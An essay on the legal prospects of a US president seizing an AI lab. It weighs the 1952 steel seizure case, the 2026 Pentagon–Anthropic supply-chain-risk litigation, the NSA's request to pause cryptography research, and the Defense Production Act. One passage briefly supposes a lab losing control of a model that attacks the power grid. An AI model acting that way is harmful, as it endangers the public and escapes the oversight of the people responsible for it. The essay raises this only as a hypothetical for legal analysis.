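Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010) that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel cannot be relied on to tell a president no. The president appoints its head and can fire its lawyers, and they know what the White House wants to hear. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in the office, replied that respect for its own precedents and professional pride do restrain the office. Counting its opinions cannot settle the disagreement, because an agency often drops its question when the office signals that the answer will be no, and the office then writes no opinion.

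The best evidence for Morrison's view comes from 2004. Jack Goldsmith, then head of the office, concluded that part of President George W. Bush's secret surveillance program had no adequate legal basis. James Comey refused to approve it, though he was only Acting Attorney General that week because John Ashcroft was in the hospital. Bush renewed the program anyway, and changed it only when he learned that senior officials were ready to resign.

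In 2011 the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel thought that the air war in Libya would need approval from Congress after sixty days. President Obama instead accepted the view of his White House Counsel and the State Department's top lawyer, who thought it would not, and the bombing continued. This broke no rule, because a president may choose which legal advice to follow.

For the first half of 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the office had no Senate-confirmed head, and The New York Times reported that spring that the White House had sidelined it. The Senate confirmed T. Elliot Gaiser, a former solicitor general of Ohio, to lead it that summer. The office's best-known opinions since then, on Natcast, Sable and private advisers, all gave the administration what it wanted. The office may have refused other requests in private. But the opinion that has come to light on the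 Pentagon's stakes is from the budget office, and the Justice Department's lawyers cannot restrain a president on a legal question if someone else answers it.

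## What does 1952 warn about a move against an AI lab?

No president has seized an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. But in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force the AI lab Anthropic to supply its models on the government's terms. Anthropic refused, the administration tried to cut it off from government business instead, and the company sued. The two resulting cases are the best evidence so far of how judges would respond if a president took over a lab.

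### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a model that writes text and computer code and can carry out tasks on its own. American defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

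Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk," a category Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

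Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The written justification came afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. On 4 March its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

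Hegseth had used two procurement laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Lin blocked the government's measures in March | The judges refused on 8 April to suspend the label |
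| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon, two to one |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had given it no chance to respond, and had gone beyond the 2010 law. By then the government's lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery and were arguing that it might tamper with later versions. The Washington judges found that kind of fear reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

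Anthropic also cited the steel case in California, arguing that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order the ban. It lost on that claim. Lin said its passing references to procurement statutes did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his powers. We can learn little from that ruling about a seizure, because choosing what the government buys is much closer to a president's ordinary job than taking over a company.

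The Pentagon can now keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, saying that the court's ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November.

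### Asking instead of ordering

News reports in December 2026 described a gentler approach. According to the New York Times, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

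VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had started the conversation. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

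A president needs no statute to make a request, and a company that agrees to it has nothing to challenge in court. Truman's requests in 1952 also worked better than his seizure order. The steelworkers put off one strike and ended another because he asked them to.

But a government request can be hard to refuse, especially for a company that has just seen what happened to Anthropic. VandeHei also reported that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some models. If officials can do that without publishing a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are cooperating freely or giving in to a threat.

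### What the Defense Production Act allows now

The law Hegseth mentioned is the one Truman's advisers passed over in 1952, though Congress has changed it a good deal since. Its main power today lets a president make a company accept an order he considers necessary for national defense and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also direct how materials, services and facilities are used. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

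Other parts of the Act let the government finance production and demand information. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the power to demand information to make AI labs report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act no longer lets a president take a company's property. That power was in the part Congress let lapse in 1953.

Most of the rest also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. The administration evidently considers the Act to be in force, since it was still using it in late October 2026, when Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. It had also used the Act for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026)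 complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing industries they favor.

Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has decided whether the Act could make a lab drop its limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same product with two sentences removed from the contract. Lin's findings support the government's argument, because the limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to do something it now refuses to do, the company could have argued more convincingly that it did not sell such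 a product.

The Act also excludes employment contracts from the orders it covers, so a president can use it to put the Pentagon's order ahead of a bank's, but not to stop an engineer from resigning.

### Would today's Supreme Court defer?

A White House adviser could easily repeat the optimistic forecast of 1952. Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, and Trump appointed three of those. The Court has given him important victories. Yet in February 2026 it ruled against him, six to three, on one of his most important economic policies.

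Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, a George W. Bush appointee, wrote the main opinion. Two of Trump's three appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with the result, as did Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, appointed by Barack Obama, and Ketanji Brown Jackson, appointed by Biden. Trump's third appointee, Brett Kavanaugh, dissented, as did Clarence Thomas, appointed by George H. W. Bush, and Samuel Alito, appointed by George W. Bush.

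Truman did slightly better than Trump with his own appointees, winning two of their four votes. Trump's lawyers lost even though they claimed less than Truman's had, conceding that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

The table compares that ruling with three that went the government's way.

| Case | Result for the government | Vote | Trump appointees on its side | What the Court decided |
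|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) | Won | 5–4 | 1 of 1 | A statute let the president bar travelers from certain countries |
| *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | Won | 9–0 | 3 of 3 | Congress could make TikTok's Chinese owner sell it or close it in the United States |
| *Trump v. CASA* (2025) | Won | 6–3 | 3 of 3 | Judges generally may not block a policy for people who have not sued |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Lost | 6–3 | 1 of 3 | No statute authorized the tariffs |

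*CASA* ended most nationwide injunctions, which had let a single trial judge stop a policy everywhere. That is a major gain for presidents, but it would hardly matter in a seizure, because a lab suing to get its property back needs an order that covers only itself, as the steel companies did.

The TikTok case is the most encouraging precedent for a president who wants to move against a technology company. All nine justices accepted the government's national security argument, even though the law at issue threatened a service that about 170 million Americans used. But Congress had passed that law and named TikTok in it.

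The justices have also let Trump remove the heads of several agencies while lawsuits continued. But they have refused for now to let him remove the head of the Copyright Office, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*, or Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Court has generally been generous to presidents who are managing the executive branch or using a power Congress clearly gave them, and a president who took over a lab without a statute would be doing neither.

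### Counting friendly judges

In the Washington case, counting judges by who appointed them seemed to work. Trump had appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, and both were skeptical of Anthropic at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They then voted for the Pentagon. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* had called the panel "as good as it gets for the administration," but the third judge, George H. W. Bush appointee Karen Henderson, dissented.

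The administration could not choose its judges, either. A lab can often sue where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic meant San Francisco and a Biden appointee. A win before a friendly panel may not last, as Truman's lawyers found when Holtzoff ruled for them and Pine then ruled against them. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up Anthropic's case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

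Every judge reviewing a seizure would also have to consider whether Congress had authorized it. If Congress plainly had not, the president could lose the votes of several friendly judges at once, as Truman did.

### Treating past practice as law

A lawyer defending the seizure of a lab could compile a list of precedents much like Perlman's. It might begin with the steel case's dissenters and their examples, then add the stakes the government has taken in dozens of companies since 2025, Biden's reporting order and the National Security Agency's request. The companies agreed to most of these measures, or at least did not fight them in court, so the list would be weaker than it looked. Jackson thought the 1941 seizure of North American Aviation's plant proved little for a similar reason, since its owners had welcomed it.

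Labs that cooperate with the government now may be adding to the precedents a later administration could cite. If several labs pause research whenever an agency asks, that administration could say the industry has always accepted the government's authority over it. A lab could protect itself by stating in writing that it is acting voluntarily.

Past practice does sometimes help a president in court. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let presidents Carter and Reagan suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran to free the hostages in Tehran. No statute specifically allowed this, but presidents had settled such claims for almost two centuries, and Congress had gone along. Presidents have no comparable history of taking over technology companies. In the tariff case, the lack of precedent counted against Trump, because no earlier president had used the 1977 law to impose a tariff.

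The best modern example of the government taking control of large private companies is its takeover of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008. President George W. Bush had signed a law allowing it less than six weeks earlier.

### Relying on the courts to avoid the issue

In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon the kind of cautious ruling that Truman's advisers had hoped for, refusing to suspend the label while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. National Review reports that they also conceded the label might violate procurement law.

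The strategy failed in California in less than three weeks. Lin blocked the government's measures in March because she thought Anthropic would probably win and would suffer harm that money could not repair. The government had good reason to expect judges to be cautious, but its strategy required both courts to be cautious and only one was.

Judges would find it harder to justify caution if the government were taking over a lab. The D.C. Circuit judges were considering lost sales, which a company can measure and perhaps recover. A lab whose trade secrets were about to pass to the government would have a much stronger claim to immediate protection.

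Avoiding the constitutional question also no longer guarantees that the president keeps what he took. Lin rejected the claim based on the steel case but still ruled against the government, partly because of what officials had said in public. Truman called the steel companies' demands outrageous on national radio and television, which made little difference to his case. If a president attacks a lab's opinions today, its lawyers can use his words as evidence that he is punishing it for speech.

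### Passing over a statute

The Pentagon could easily have stopped using Claude by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department used a rarely invoked statute when ordinary procurement procedures were available. In California, the department also admitted to procedural errors under the 2010 law. That law required Hegseth to find that no less drastic measure would do, but the government's files didn't describe any alternative he had considered.

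Still, the Pentagon won in Washington because it had a statute to cite, whereas Truman's lawyers told the courts that he didn't need one.

A president who wanted to take over an AI lab would still have one of the options Truman neglected. Under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the government can seize the plant of a company that fails to fill a military order. But the section applies only to articles or materials for the exclusive use of the armed forces. Judges would have to decide whether a model that customers reach over the internet is an article, and whether an order for one can be exclusive when the lab sells much the same model to everyone. The section might work for a special military version of a model, but it seems a poor basis for taking an entire company.

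If the president ignored Section 18 and claimed inherent power, the lab's lawyers would argue that Congress has already said when he can seize a supplier and has never restored the broader requisition power. This argument is good but weaker than the one against Truman, because Congress has held no vote on seizing AI labs comparable to the House's 1947 vote.

Trump's tariffs show the risk of passing over a statute. On the day he lost in court, he turned to a 1974 law that allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days. It gave him less than he wanted, but he could have used it from the start.

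### The case that a seizure would stand

Some scholars think the courts would be, or should be, more accommodating. Edward Corwin, a leading expert on the presidency, attacked the steel decision in a 1953 article. He argued that presidents have some power to act in emergencies without a statute, as long as Congress has not restricted it, and that Congress is the proper body to stop a president who goes too far. On that view, a president could seize a lab first and defend the seizure by arguing that no law about AI forbids it.

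Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that courts and legislatures do little to restrain presidents in a crisis, because they lack the information and speed, and that public opinion is the real limit. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere during a war fits their view. The steel case is an exception, though Truman's unpopularity helps explain it.

A friendlier court might also see a greater danger than a shortage of steel. Suppose a lab had lost control of a model that was attacking the power grid, and its managers refused to shut it down. The Mexican War ruling of 1852 would support quick action against such a danger, and so would Clark's opinion in the steel case if no statute covered the situation. The court would probably uphold a short takeover to stop the attack.

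A takeover meant to get better terms for the Pentagon, or to keep a lab's technology for years, would be much harder to defend. Just Security argues that judges should defer to decisions about which tools the military uses, but less so to legal penalties on a company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's need to depend on its suppliers. But Thayer too accepts that a company may "decline its business" with the government, and a seizure would take away that choice.

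### Why a lab is not a steel mill

Truman could take over the mills by telegram because the furnaces could not be moved and the managers and workers stayed. A president who seized an AI lab the same way might lose its employees, who are the most valuable part of the company.

A lab depends on relatively few researchers, who could find other work quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they might behave differently toward a president than a board. But there are signs that some would resist. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, within days of its lawsuit.

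Many AI labs rent computing power from cloud companies, so a president who took over such a lab would also need those companies to cooperate, or would have to seize their data centers.

An AI model is easier to take than a steel mill. Its weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, are computer files that someone with access can copy in hours, and the copy works as well as the original. Truman needed the mills for as long as he needed steel, but a president might need a lab for only the one night it takes to copy the weights.

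How much a president would gain from a copy of the model depends on what he wants. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. A copy would therefore keep working but soon fall behind its competitors. That might satisfy a president who wanted one particular ability, such as breaking codes, but one who wanted to stay ahead of China would also need the researchers.

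The lab could also act first. A steel company could not hide a blast furnace, but a lab that expected a seizure could copy its weights to another country or delete them. Either might be a crime, depending on the circumstances, and copying the weights abroad could put them within reach of the foreign spies the president was worried about. An announced threat with three days' notice, like Hegseth's, would be dangerous because it would give the lab time to do either.

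Courts can do less to repair the damage than they could in 1952. When the justices ruled against Truman, the companies got back the same mills they had lost. A judge can order officials to delete their copies of a model, but cannot make them forget how the lab built it, or be sure that nobody kept a copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government may owe compensation when it discloses a company's trade secrets. Compensation would help the owners but would not make the information secret again. How much an AI lab's secrets are worth would also be an even harder question than the one Vinson asked Perlman about the mills.

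A president could therefore lose in court and still get most of what he wanted. Trump's tariffs brought in well over $100 billion in the year before the Court struck them down, and he used them throughout to bargain with other countries. Anthropic took ten days to file its lawsuits. If Hegseth had sent people to copy Claude on 27 February, they would have finished long before Lin could rule.

This weakens the warning from 1952 for a president who cares only about the first few days, but it also gives judges a reason to act faster. The justices' wage freeze of May 1952 is a useful model because it blocked the one step they could not easily have undone. If the government seized a lab, a judge could do the same on the first night by letting federal officers guard the building but forbidding anyone to copy the weights.
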